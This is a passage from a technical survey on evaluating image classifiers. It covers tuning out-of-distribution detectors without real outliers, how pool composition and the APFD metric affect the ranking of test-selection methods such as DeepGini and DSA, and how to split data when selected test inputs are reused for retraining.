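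The simplest substitute for the test outliers is noise. Mondal and colleagues draw each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation σ, and clip it to the range from 0 to 255. They tune the detector to separate these images from ID images, trying σ = 32, 64 and 128. Earlier papers tuned ReAct and VRA on noise for ImageNet.

Detectors can also be tuned on ID images altered with the fast gradient sign method, using steps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. The attack is meant to move an image into a region where training images are rare. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* tuned detectors this way in 2018, although Mondal and colleagues later presented the method as new to OOD detection. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* also used it for every detector in its comparison that needed tuning, on the grounds that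 it gives more realistic results than tuning on OOD samples. However, an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the detector may learn to spot the alteration instead of an unknown class.

### Leaving out some of the known classes

The third substitute, which Mondal and colleagues propose, uses real photographs of classes that a network has not seen. For CIFAR-10 with two held-out classes, it works like this:

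1. Pick two of the ten classes at random, say cats and trucks.
2. Train a new network of the same design on the other eight classes. Cats and trucks are now unknown classes for this network.
3. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the eight known classes and the two held-out ones.
4. Repeat the first three steps with other random pairs of classes.
5. Find the detector settings that best separate known from held-out classes on average, over all the networks and tuning sets.
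6. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all ten classes.

Let φ be the detector's settings, M the number of held-out classes, N the number of new networks and S the number of tuning sets per network. The loss to minimise is

ℓ(φ | M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ L(φ; fᵢ, Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ),

where fᵢ is the i-th new network, and Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the known and held-out images in its j-th tuning set. L is the negative of the AUROC. Mondal and colleagues search for the best φ with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Averaging over many networks makes the result depend less on which classes were left out.

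If M is too small, the held-out classes give little idea of what outliers can look like, but if it is too large, the new networks differ too much from the original. Mondal and colleagues find the best φ for each candidate M, recompute the loss on fresh tuning sets, and keep the M with the lowest loss. They choose the noise level and the size of the alteration in the same way.

This selection rule has two weaknesses. The fresh images come from the same held-out classes, so this is another case of within-source validation. The rule also compares scores on tasks of unequal difficulty, so it can select a value of M only because its held-out classes are easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, the results reported for ASH, KNN and PLF match those for ten held-out classes. With 30 held-out classes, each of these detectors would have scored about 0.9 points higher on real outliers.

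The main cost is the extra networks:

| ID data | Values of M tried | Random choices for each M | Extra networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5, 10, … 40 | 10 | 80 |
| ImageNet-200 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 50, 100, … 300 | 5 | 30 |

The same extra networks can be used for every detector, but a new network design needs a new set. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation for large language models or for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

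An older method, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018), also treats known classes as outliers, but uses them to train the detector itself. It divides the classes into groups and trains one network per group, with that group as the outliers. With 100 classes and five groups, each network treats 80 classes as known and 20 as outliers. The method still uses a small set of real outliers to choose checkpoints.

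### Which substitute works best?

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, VRA reached an AUROC of 71.8% when tuned on noise, 85.7% on altered images and 86.2% on held-out classes. Averaged over all six test datasets, the results for the five detectors were:

| Detector (number of settings) | CIFAR-10: noise | CIFAR-10: altered images | CIFAR-10: held-out classes | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: altered images | CIFAR-100: held-out classes |
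|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN (1) | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ReAct (1) | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| ASH (1) | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| VRA (3) | 74.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF (7) | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

The choice of substitute for the test outliers hardly affects KNN but greatly affects VRA and PLF. On CIFAR-100, ASH ranks second and PLF last when all five detectors are tuned on noise, but the two swap places when the detectors are tuned on held-out classes.

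Noise looks nothing like a photograph, so many different settings probably separate it from ID images almost perfectly. If so, tuning on noise does not favor the settings that also work on photographs. The results for VRA fit this explanation, since its AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers had a standard deviation of 9.7 points after tuning on noise, compared with 0.6 after tuning on held-out classes.

The advantage of held-out classes is less consistent on ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues tested one network on ImageNet-200 and two on full ImageNet, with five test datasets each. Held-out classes gave the best result in 19 of 30 comparisons for VRA and PLF, but in only 9 of 45 for the detectors with one setting. Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes gave the best PLF result on all five datasets for a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, but their table shows this for only three datasets, and noise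 did better on Textures and OpenImage-O.

Mondal and colleagues also compared held-out classes with OpenOOD's validation outliers. There were 40 comparisons, covering five detectors, four ID datasets, and near and far outliers. The validation outliers gave the higher AUROC in 24 of them and the held-out classes in 16. The results for full ImageNet were:

| Detector | Near: validation outliers | Near: held-out classes | Far: validation outliers | Far: held-out classes |
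|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 78.22% | 95.74% | 95.26% |
| VRA | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

Across ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet, tuning on held-out classes gave better results than tuning on the validation outliers in eight of the ten comparisons on near outliers, but worse results in all ten on far outliers. These results only partly support Mondal and colleagues' expectation that a detector tuned on hard outliers would also handle easy ones. The validation outliers also have an advantage on the far group because they come from OpenImage-O, one of that group's three datasets.

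Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable, which is fair for KNN, ReAct and ASH, where the largest loss is 1.7 points. But VRA and PLF, which gained most from held-out classes in the comparison with noise, lose 3.0 and 3.4 points on far outliers for full ImageNet. Held-out classes are a reasonable choice when no real outliers are available, but these results give little reason to prefer them otherwise.

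### Do the settings carry over to the full network?

Tuning on held-out classes assumes that settings found on the new networks also suit the original. This can fail if a setting depends on the scale of a network's features. Lee and Kang studied one such setting, a constant α that multiplies the variance of the class distances. On OpenImage-O, the best α was 0.0761 for one version of ResNet-50 and 0.0073 for another that differed only in how it was trained.

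VRA and PLF partly avoid this problem because Mondal and colleagues express the limits in both as quantiles. Unlike a fixed limit, a rule such as "set the lowest 30% of activations to zero" adjusts to the scale of each network.

Lee and Kang also tried choosing α with held-out classes on CIFAR-100. The detector's AUROC was lower than that of their untuned reference, and the chosen α varied by a factor of ten between sets of held-out classes. The lower AUROC is weak evidence against the method, because choosing α on real validation outliers also gave an AUROC below the reference, by 0.1 points. The variation in α is a stronger objection, though a large change in α does not necessarily change the AUROC much. Lee and Kang mention the experiment only briefly and leave open whether a better substitute exists.

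A more recent method, from Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, needs no extra networks. Their detector measures how sharply a loss computed from the class scores curves around an image's features. To choose its one setting, they make artificial outliers by masking some of the class scores that the original network gives to ID images. They therefore tune the detector on the same network it will be used with, but masked scores may be no closer to real outliers than noise is.

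### Detectors with nothing to tune

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) argue in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that a detector should have no hyperparameters that depend on the outliers it will encounter. Their detector computes its confidence from cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. It beat existing methods on Shafaei and colleagues' OD-test. It was also at least comparable on the conventional test, even though that test allowed the other methods to be tuned on outliers from the test source.

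Lee and Kang's untuned reference gives the logarithm of the variance a fixed weight of 1. Tuning could have gained little here, since average AUROC on ImageNet rose only from 89.1% to 89.6% when Lee and Kang used the test data to find the best weight and one other constant separately for each network.

A detector that needs no tuning can still depend heavily on the network. The energy score, which combines all of a network's class scores into one number, has no setting that needs outliers. Its average AUROC was 83.6% and 52.5% on the two versions of ResNet-50, while plain confidence scored 81.1% and 77.5%, so which detector is better depends on how the network was trained. It can also depend on the type of outlier. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang's reference scored 76.5%, below plain confidence at 78.1%, although its overall average is higher.

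Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, tested whether detector rankings become stable when nobody tunes on outliers. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and matched these datasets with seven OOD datasets, which gave 16 usable pairs. They ran ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with standard settings, and used only the last layer for Mahalanobis because choosing how to weight the layers requires outliers. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data, and again with real outliers for tuning.

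| Comparison | All training data, no outliers | A tenth of the data, no outliers | All training data, tuned on outliers | A tenth of the data, tuned on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats plain confidence | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats plain confidence | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

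No detector won on every pair without tuning. With less training data, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector switched ranks, whether or not they were tuned on outliers. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate. With 512 features, the matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 training images to estimate them from.

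They also built two artificial two-dimensional datasets to show that neither kind of detector is always better. In the first, the outliers lie far from all ID points and from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is very confident there, so plain confidence has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on the distance to the nearest training point reaches 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points nearby. Plain confidence reaches 100% on this dataset, and the distance detector reaches 32.5%.

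Removing the settings therefore cannot produce a ranking that holds for all outliers. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and recommend looking for narrower problems on which detectors perform consistently.

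## How does the make-up of the pool affect which test-selection method finds most failures?

Researchers who compare test-selection methods choose how many clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs go into the unlabelled pool. That mixture changes the methods' scores and can change which method ranks first.

### How the main methods choose

Each of the main families has a simple rule:

- Uncertainty methods pick inputs on which the network hesitates. DeepGini gives an input with class probabilities pᵢ the score 1 − Σ pᵢ². The output (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.34, so people label the first of these inputs sooner.
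- Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold, and favours inputs that cover a large share of the neurons.
- Surprise methods compare an input with the training data. Distance-based surprise (DSA) is a/b, where a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class.
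- Diversity methods score a whole set of inputs. They run each input through a pretrained network and choose the set whose features vary most.
- Cross-entropy sampling makes the selected set resemble the pool. If P(b) is the share of the pool whose features fall in bin b, and Q(b) is the same share for the selected set, it minimises −Σ P(b) log Q(b).

Cross-entropy sampling is meant for estimating accuracy, and the other four kinds were designed mainly to find failures.

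### APFD and its ceiling

Many studies let a method order the whole pool and then measure how early the failures appear. The usual score is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If m of the n inputs are failures and they stand at positions o₁, …, oₘ, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₘ)/(mn) + 1/(2n).

With ten inputs and failures at positions 1 and 4, APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80.

The best possible ordering puts the failures at positions 1 to m, which add up to m(m + 1)/2. The ceiling is therefore

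1 − (m + 1)/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1 − m/(2n).

In a pool of n inputs with m failures, the worst ordering puts all the failures last and scores m/(2n), and a random ordering averages 0.5. If the share of failures rises from 5% to 50%, the highest possible score drops from 0.975 to 0.75.

APFD is closely related to AUROC. Let A be the chance that a random failure comes before a random correctly classified input, and let q = m/n be the share of failures. Then

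APFD = q/2 + (1 − q)A.

In the example, the failure comes first in 14 of the 16 pairs, so A = 0.875 and APFD = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.80. Rescaling APFD so that the floor becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1 gives A.

| Share of failures | Floor | Ceiling | APFD of a method with A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

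Within one pool, q is the same for every method, so the ceiling cannot change their ranking. But raw scores cannot be compared between pools with different shares of failures.

### DeepGini on adversarial and corrupted digits

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of the same name and compared it with coverage methods. For one MNIST network, the methods ordered the 10,000 clean test digits, then the same digits plus 39,705 adversarial ones made with four attacks. DeepGini scored 0.984 on the clean pool and 0.991 on the mixed one, while no coverage method exceeded 0.66 on either.

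One coverage method scored 0.001 on the mixed pool, meaning it put nearly all the failures at the end of its ranking. Its rule stops distinguishing between inputs after the first 96, and ordering the rest at random would have scored about 0.5, so something other than coverage, perhaps the order of the files, must have decided most of the ranking.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 32,200 networks on four datasets, ran every experiment 100 times, and compared 39 methods. They added corrupted inputs to the clean test data instead of adversarial ones. DeepGini again beat the coverage methods. It scored 98.2% on clean MNIST, almost the same as in the original study, but only 87.8% on the mixture of clean and corrupted digits.

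Different shares of failures explain little of the 11.3-point gap between the two results. If nearly all of the adversarial digits fooled the network, about 80% of the original mixed pool were failures, and no raw APFD could have exceeded 0.60. Feng and colleagues could reach 0.991 only because they rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1. Weiss and Tonella do not say whether they did the same. Their networks classified about 93.7% of the mixed pool correctly, so the highest possible raw score was about 0.968. If 87.8% is a raw score, rescaling raises it to 90.3%, so rescaling accounts for at most 2.5 points of the gap.

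The rest probably comes from the inputs the networks got right. In the original pool, these were almost all clean digits, which are easy to tell from attacked ones. In the replication, the corrupted half of the pool must have had an accuracy of about 88%. Blur and noise tend to make a network less certain even when its answer is correct, which puts many correctly classified digits near the top of the ranking, among the failures.

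Changing the pool also changed the order of the methods. The table gives APFD on clean inputs and on the mixture with corrupted ones:

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 72.4% |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 72.3% |
| Dropout uncertainty | 97.4% | 90.6% | 83.7% | 73.1% |
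| DSA | 92.5% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| Coverage of unusually high outputs | 51.3% | 70.4% | 49.7% | 59.6% |

Dropout uncertainty, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, trailed DeepGini on clean images but led on both mixtures. On MNIST, a coverage method that was no better than chance on clean digits slightly overtook DSA on the mixture. DeepGini never clearly beat the much simpler rule in the second row. For a network with two classes, the two rules are equivalent, because DeepGini's score is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the higher probability, and this score rises as p falls towards one half.

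### Do adversarial pools favour methods that read the output?

Weiss and Tonella left out adversarial inputs because they believe these give DeepGini an unfair advantage. They argue that most attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The wrong class then wins only narrowly and the other classes keep fairly high probabilities, which is the pattern DeepGini uses to select inputs. Coverage and surprise methods don't use those probabilities, so they don't gain the same advantage.

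The argument holds for attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, but not for an attack that keeps going, such as the version of BIM that always takes 50 steps and leaves the network's confidence higher than usual. Weiss and Tonella mention that adversarial examples easily fool the highest-probability rule when they discuss the limits of their results.

A recent study shows how much depends on the details of the pool. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, build a separate adversarial pool for each network:

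1. They run four attacks on the network. Three of them may change each pixel value by up to 8/255: the fast gradient sign method, BIM with ten steps, and PGD, which is BIM from a random starting point.
2. The fourth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a small total change that produces a wrong answer.
3. They merge the results of all four attacks into one pool, which replaces the clean images. The inputs that the network still classifies correctly are failed attacks.

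Their own method, NCIP, favours inputs whose predicted probabilities vary between checkpoints and whose top two classes have similar probabilities at the final checkpoint. It chooses the checkpoints using neural collapse, the tendency of a network's class directions to become evenly spaced late in training.

The study reports RAUC, which is essentially APFD divided by its ceiling. This fixes the best possible score at 1 but leaves the floor where it was, and a random ordering gets about 1/(2 − q). On the adversarial pools, random ordering averaged 0.834, which implies that about 80% of the inputs were failures. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it scored 0.748, which implies 66%. With that share, the reported scores can be converted into A, the chance that a failure comes before a correct input:

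| Method | RAUC, clean | RAUC, adversarial | A, clean | A, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.942 | 0.836 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| DSA | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| TDPR | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| NCIP | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

TDPR learns to rank inputs from how the network's answers changed during training. Its RAUC is higher on the adversarial pool, but its ordering there is worse. DeepGini's RAUC of 0.836 is only 0.088 above the 0.748 that chance gives.

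Using the network's output gave DeepGini no advantage over DSA in this pool. One possible reason is that three of the four attacks don't stop at the smallest change that fools the network. Another is that the correctly classified inputs have also been attacked, so the network may be unsure about them too. Feng and colleagues mixed their adversarial digits with clean ones, which made the two groups much easier to tell apart. The two studies also use different datasets and networks, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences matters most.

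A pool with this many failures also leaves little room for methods to differ at the top of the ranking. Over the first 500 inputs, random ordering averages 0.795 and the best eight methods average between 0.940 and 0.966. Liu and colleagues describe NCIP as second best by this measure, but five methods in their table, including DeepGini, have higher averages.

### Pools built to expose blind spots

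Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately built pools on which selection methods should fail. They examined 11 methods: eight for finding failures, two for estimating accuracy, and random selection. From the way the methods work, they predicted three weaknesses:

- Failure-finding methods waste labels on inputs that the network classifies correctly but with little certainty.
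- They overlook inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence.
- Methods that use the outputs of a hidden layer depend on which layer the user picks.

The preprint *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm to make misleading inputs. The algorithm starts from test images, changes their brightness and contrast, adds blur and noise, and keeps the versions closest to being either correctly classified with uncertainty or misclassified with confidence. For most datasets, an uncertain but correct input must have a highest class probability of at most 0.5, with the second-highest no more than 0.01 below it. A confident failure must have a wrong class with a probability above 0.95.

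Hu and colleagues then added these inputs to the original test set, as many as people were allowed to label, which was 10% of the test set. Their score divides the number of failures found by the number of failures in the pool or by the labelling budget, whichever is smaller. Averages over five image datasets with two networks each were as follows:

| Method | Original pool | Uncertain but correct inputs added | Confident failures added |
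|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

When the pool contained inputs that the network classified correctly but with uncertainty, the highest-probability rule dropped from first place to last, below random selection, a relative fall of 86.85%. ATS and PRIMA handled these inputs best because they do not simply select the most uncertain ones. ATS looks for varied patterns among the three most probable classes. PRIMA slightly alters the inputs and the network and learns which changes in the output indicate a failure.

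These are worst cases, because the algorithm used the network's probabilities and the true labels, and it supplied enough decoys to fill the whole labelling budget. If a pool contained 100 decoys and people labelled 1,000 inputs, a method could waste at most a tenth of the labels on them. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible but does not measure how often natural data would cause it.

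Part of the drop in the last column comes from how the score is calculated. One MNIST network misclassifies 113 of the 10,000 test digits, and DeepGini finds 95% of them, or about 107, when people label 1,000. After Hu and colleagues add 1,000 confident failures, the divisor in the score rises from 113 to 1,000, so the same 107 failures give the reported score of 0.11. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 already had more than 2,000 failures, so the divisor did not change and DeepGini stayed at 0.79. DeepGini misses the confident failures, but they do not stop it from finding the others.

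The preprint reports that confident failures lower scores by 39.8% on average. Two of the original scores used to calculate this average contradict an earlier table in the same paper, which gives 0.47 instead of 0.93 for one method and 0.25 instead of 0.76 for another. With the earlier table's values, the average fall is about a quarter.

The number of classes in the pool also matters. One method, MCP, spreads its choices evenly over the boundaries between pairs of classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, but 100 classes give 9,900, far more than the 1,000 available labels. MCP found 91% of the possible failures for one MNIST network but only 15% for one CIFAR-100 network, about the same as random selection.

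### Pools that are half ID and half OOD

Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 earlier papers on test selection and counted the kinds of data they tested on:

| Kind of data | Papers out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 23 |
| Adversarial inputs | 11 |
| Corrupted inputs | 8 |
| Natural shift, such as a different collection | 2 |
| Label shift, meaning changed proportions of the classes | 0 |

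Their own study covers all of these and adds a shift over time. It compares 15 methods in 1,640 scenarios. Each scenario consists of one of 30 combinations of pool and network, one of four budgets from 50 to 200 labels, and a method that applies to that combination. The data include digits, film reviews, Android apps and road images with steering angles.

For classification, DSA found most failures. An average selection of 125 inputs contained 105 failures with DSA and 59 with DeepGini, and DSA was in the leading statistical group in 21 of 22 settings. For steering angles, which have no class probabilities for DeepGini to read, neuron coverage led with 66. The next table shows the average number of failures among those 125 inputs for one MNIST network:

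| Pool | Accuracy on the pool | Random | DeepGini | DSA | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.7% | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 2.0 |
| Half corrupted | 92.1% | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 | 6.8 |
| Half from another collection | 92.8% | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 | 13.0 |
| Half adversarial | 50.1% | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 | 1.8 |

DeepGini found 51 times as many failures as random selection among clean digits, but less than twice as many in the adversarial pool. Any method that picked attacked images would do well in the adversarial pool. Neuron coverage found almost no failures in it, so it must have chosen mostly clean digits.

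A count of failures also does not show how similar they are, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues grouped the misclassified inputs by their features and treated each cluster as a separate fault. In the adversarial pool, DSA found the most failures, but all 125 fell into about seven clusters. Random selection found 11 clusters, and DeepGini found 16 or 17. DSA is therefore a poor choice in that pool for finding different kinds of failure.

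DSA's lead conflicts with the earlier studies. On unaltered film reviews, DSA found 119 failures among 125 inputs for a transformer, while DeepGini found 63. DeepGini's figure is about what one would expect, because a well-calibrated two-class network is wrong half the time when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. But Weiss and Tonella also tested a transformer on these reviews, and DSA had a lower APFD than DeepGini, 66.2% against 73.5%.

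Both results could be right, since APFD covers the whole ordering and the newer study covers only the first 200 of 25,000 reviews. But Hu and colleagues looked only at the top 10% of each ranking and also found DeepGini ahead on average. Differences in the networks or the code may explain the disagreement. DSA's lead needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods hardly depends on the type of shift. But their shifted pools all have the same half-and-half mixture, so they did not test whether this holds when 5% or 95% of the inputs are OOD.

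### Estimating accuracy from a small selection

A selection full of failures gives a poor estimate of accuracy on the whole pool. Estimates from the inputs that DSA picked were off by 73 percentage points on average over the 22 classification settings. Random selection had the smallest average error, 1.97 points, followed by two diversity methods with 2.16 and 2.19. All four methods designed to estimate accuracy did worse than random selection.

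The average absolute error of random selection is close to what theory predicts, which is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.1 percentage points for an accuracy of 90% and 125 labels. This holds for any mixture of ID and OOD inputs, so a user doesn't need to know what the pool contains.

DeepEST, one of the four specialised methods, needs a fairer test. It deliberately samples likely failures more often, and its accuracy estimates had an average error of 22.7 points. For the MNIST network in the table above, 34.75 of the 125 clean digits DeepEST selected were failures, or 27.8%, while the true share was 1.3%. The difference of 26.5 points nearly equals the reported error of 26.35, so the study must have used the plain accuracy of the selected inputs. The standard correction is to give inputs with a higher chance of selection less weight in the average. Without that correction, the error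 is a poor measure of how well DeepEST can estimate accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also found random selection hard to beat. They tested cross-entropy sampling and a clustering method, PACE, with budgets of 50 to 180 labels, using features from each of the last three hidden layers. Only cross-entropy sampling on the second-to-last layer clearly beat random selection on average, giving the best estimate in 44% of cases, compared with 38% for random selection. The best layer differed between networks, and a user without labels cannot directly tell which one it is.

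## How should data be divided when selected test inputs are used for retraining?

The inputs that a selection method picks can also be used to improve the network. An experiment on this has four steps:

1. A method selects inputs from an unlabelled pool.
2. People label them. In a benchmark the labels already exist, and the experimenters simply reveal them.
3. The experimenters train the network further, on the selected inputs alone or on those inputs together with the old training data.
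4. They score the new network and compare it with the old one.

Researchers can score the retrained network on the whole pool of test inputs, on the inputs that the selection method left in the pool, or on a separate split from which no method may select. This choice can change which selection method looks best.

### Whole pool, remainder or separate split

*DeepGD* (2023) introduces a method for selecting test inputs. It adds 300 selected inputs to the training data and measures accuracy on the whole test set, including those 300. The test sets have 10,000 to 26,000 inputs. If the network had misclassified all 300 before retraining, memorising them alone would raise its accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on the smallest set and 1.2 on the largest. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) points out that a retrained network may classify such inputs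 correctly from memory, which gives developers a false sense of robustness. *DeepGD* also scores the network on transformed versions of the test set, but these include altered copies of the 300.

Testing the retrained network only on the inputs that were not selected excludes the ones it memorised, but each selection method leaves a different set of inputs. Suppose the original network gets 200 of the 1,000 inputs in a pool wrong. Method A selects 100 inputs, all of them errors. Method B selects 100 at random, 20 of which are errors. A leaves 100 errors among 900 inputs and B leaves 180, so the original network scores 800/900 = 88.9% on A's remaining inputs and 720/900 = 80.0% on B's. Reporting only the retrained network's accuracy therefore gives A an 8.9-point advantage that existed before retraining.

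Zhang, Wang and colleagues remove this head start by subtracting the old network's accuracy on the same remainder. A network that has learned nothing then gains zero, whichever method selected the inputs. But the possible gains are still unequal. If a pool has n inputs and m errors, and a method selects b inputs of which e are errors, the largest possible gain is

(m − e)/(n − b),

which is 11.1 points for A and 20.0 for B.

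| Where the network is scored | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool: gain from memorising the selection | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Remainder: accuracy before retraining | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Remainder: largest possible gain | 11.1 points | 20.0 points |
| Separate split: expected accuracy before retraining | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Separate split: largest possible gain | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |

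The unequal limits can make the worse method look better. Suppose retraining on A's selection corrects 60% of the network's errors, retraining on B's corrects 50%, and neither causes new ones. On new inputs, accuracy rises by 12 points with A and 10 with B. On the remaining test inputs, it rises by only 6.7 points (60/900) with A but 10.0 (90/900) with B.

Dividing each gain by its limit would recover the 60% and 50%, but only because the example treats all errors as equally easy to correct. The errors that A did not select may be harder to correct. Scoring both methods on the inputs that neither selected would give them the same limit, but that set would still exclude the errors that A selected.

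A separate split removes both distortions, because every method is scored on the same inputs and none can remove errors from the split. However, it leaves fewer inputs to select from. If the researcher sets aside 500 of the 1,000 inputs at random, the other 500 contain about 100 errors, and A has to find nearly all of them to fill its selection. The standard error of an 80% accuracy also rises from 1.3 points on 900 inputs to 1.8 on 500. The separate split saves labels, since it needs 500 for the score and 100 for retraining, while scoring on the remainder needs all 1,000.

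*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software-engineering venues. Nine of them tried to improve the network as well as test it, but none of the nine measured whether the new inputs helped the network on data from a different distribution. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend an independent test set that matches the conditions the network will be used in.

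To keep retraining and test data separate, *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (2022) selects retraining inputs from an enlarged training set and scores the retrained network on original and adversarial test images. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* recommends scoring on inputs that the old network got wrong and that were not selected for retraining. The old network scores zero on such a set, so every method has the same room to improve. However, the set cannot show whether the retrained network now gets wrong some inputs that the old network got right.

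### How much do unequal limits matter in practice?

One of the MNIST networks that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested misclassifies 132 of the 10,000 clean digits. The table averages over selections of 50 to 200 inputs (125 on average). The limits follow from the formula above.

| Method | Errors selected | Largest possible gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 1.33 points | 0.96 points |
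| Cross-entropy sampling | 0.3 | 1.33 points | 0.28 points |
| DeepGini | 51.3 | 0.82 points | 0.45 points |
| DSA | 59.8 | 0.73 points | 0.42 points |

Random selection gained more than twice as much as DSA, but the gap is much smaller as a share of the possible gain, about 72% for random selection and 57% for DSA. The limits on possible gain therefore explain only part of DSA's poor result. They do not explain why cross-entropy sampling did so badly, since it could have gained as much as random selection.

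The problem nearly disappears when the network makes many errors. In the pool where half the digits are adversarial, the same network misclassifies almost 5,000 inputs. Every input DSA selected was misclassified, but this lowered the limit on its gain only to 49.3 points, compared with 50.0 for random selection. The measured gains were 37.0 points for DSA and 38.3 for random selection.

Gains of that size do not show that the network now resists attacks, because the score involves no fresh attack on the new network.

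Over all 22 classification settings, KMNC had the highest average gain, at 4.37 points. KMNC is a form of neuron coverage that divides each neuron's output range into segments. A diversity method gained 4.31 points and the clustering method PACE gained 4.15. MCP and DAT, two methods designed for retraining, gained 2.85 and 4.01. These averages depend heavily on a few pools, with the adversarial digits alone contributing 1.7 of KMNC's 4.37 points. PACE was in the leading statistical group in eight settings, and KMNC in only two.

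The ranking also changed with the number of labels. STD, another diversity method, ranked last with 50 labels (0.89 points) and first with 200 (4.76 points). Uncertainty and coverage methods ranked lower as the number of labels grew. Comparisons using different numbers of labels could therefore support almost opposite conclusions.

Even on unselected inputs, the gain depends on how closely they resemble the ones used for retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained a network on 85% of one of their clusters of similar failures, and tested it on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. They did this for three clusters in each dataset:

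| Data | Gain on the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Steering angles | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

They take this as evidence that each cluster is a separate fault. This also matters for dividing the data, because a random split from the same source will contain failures much like the selected ones and so has the usual limits of within-source validation.

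### A selection split and an evaluation split

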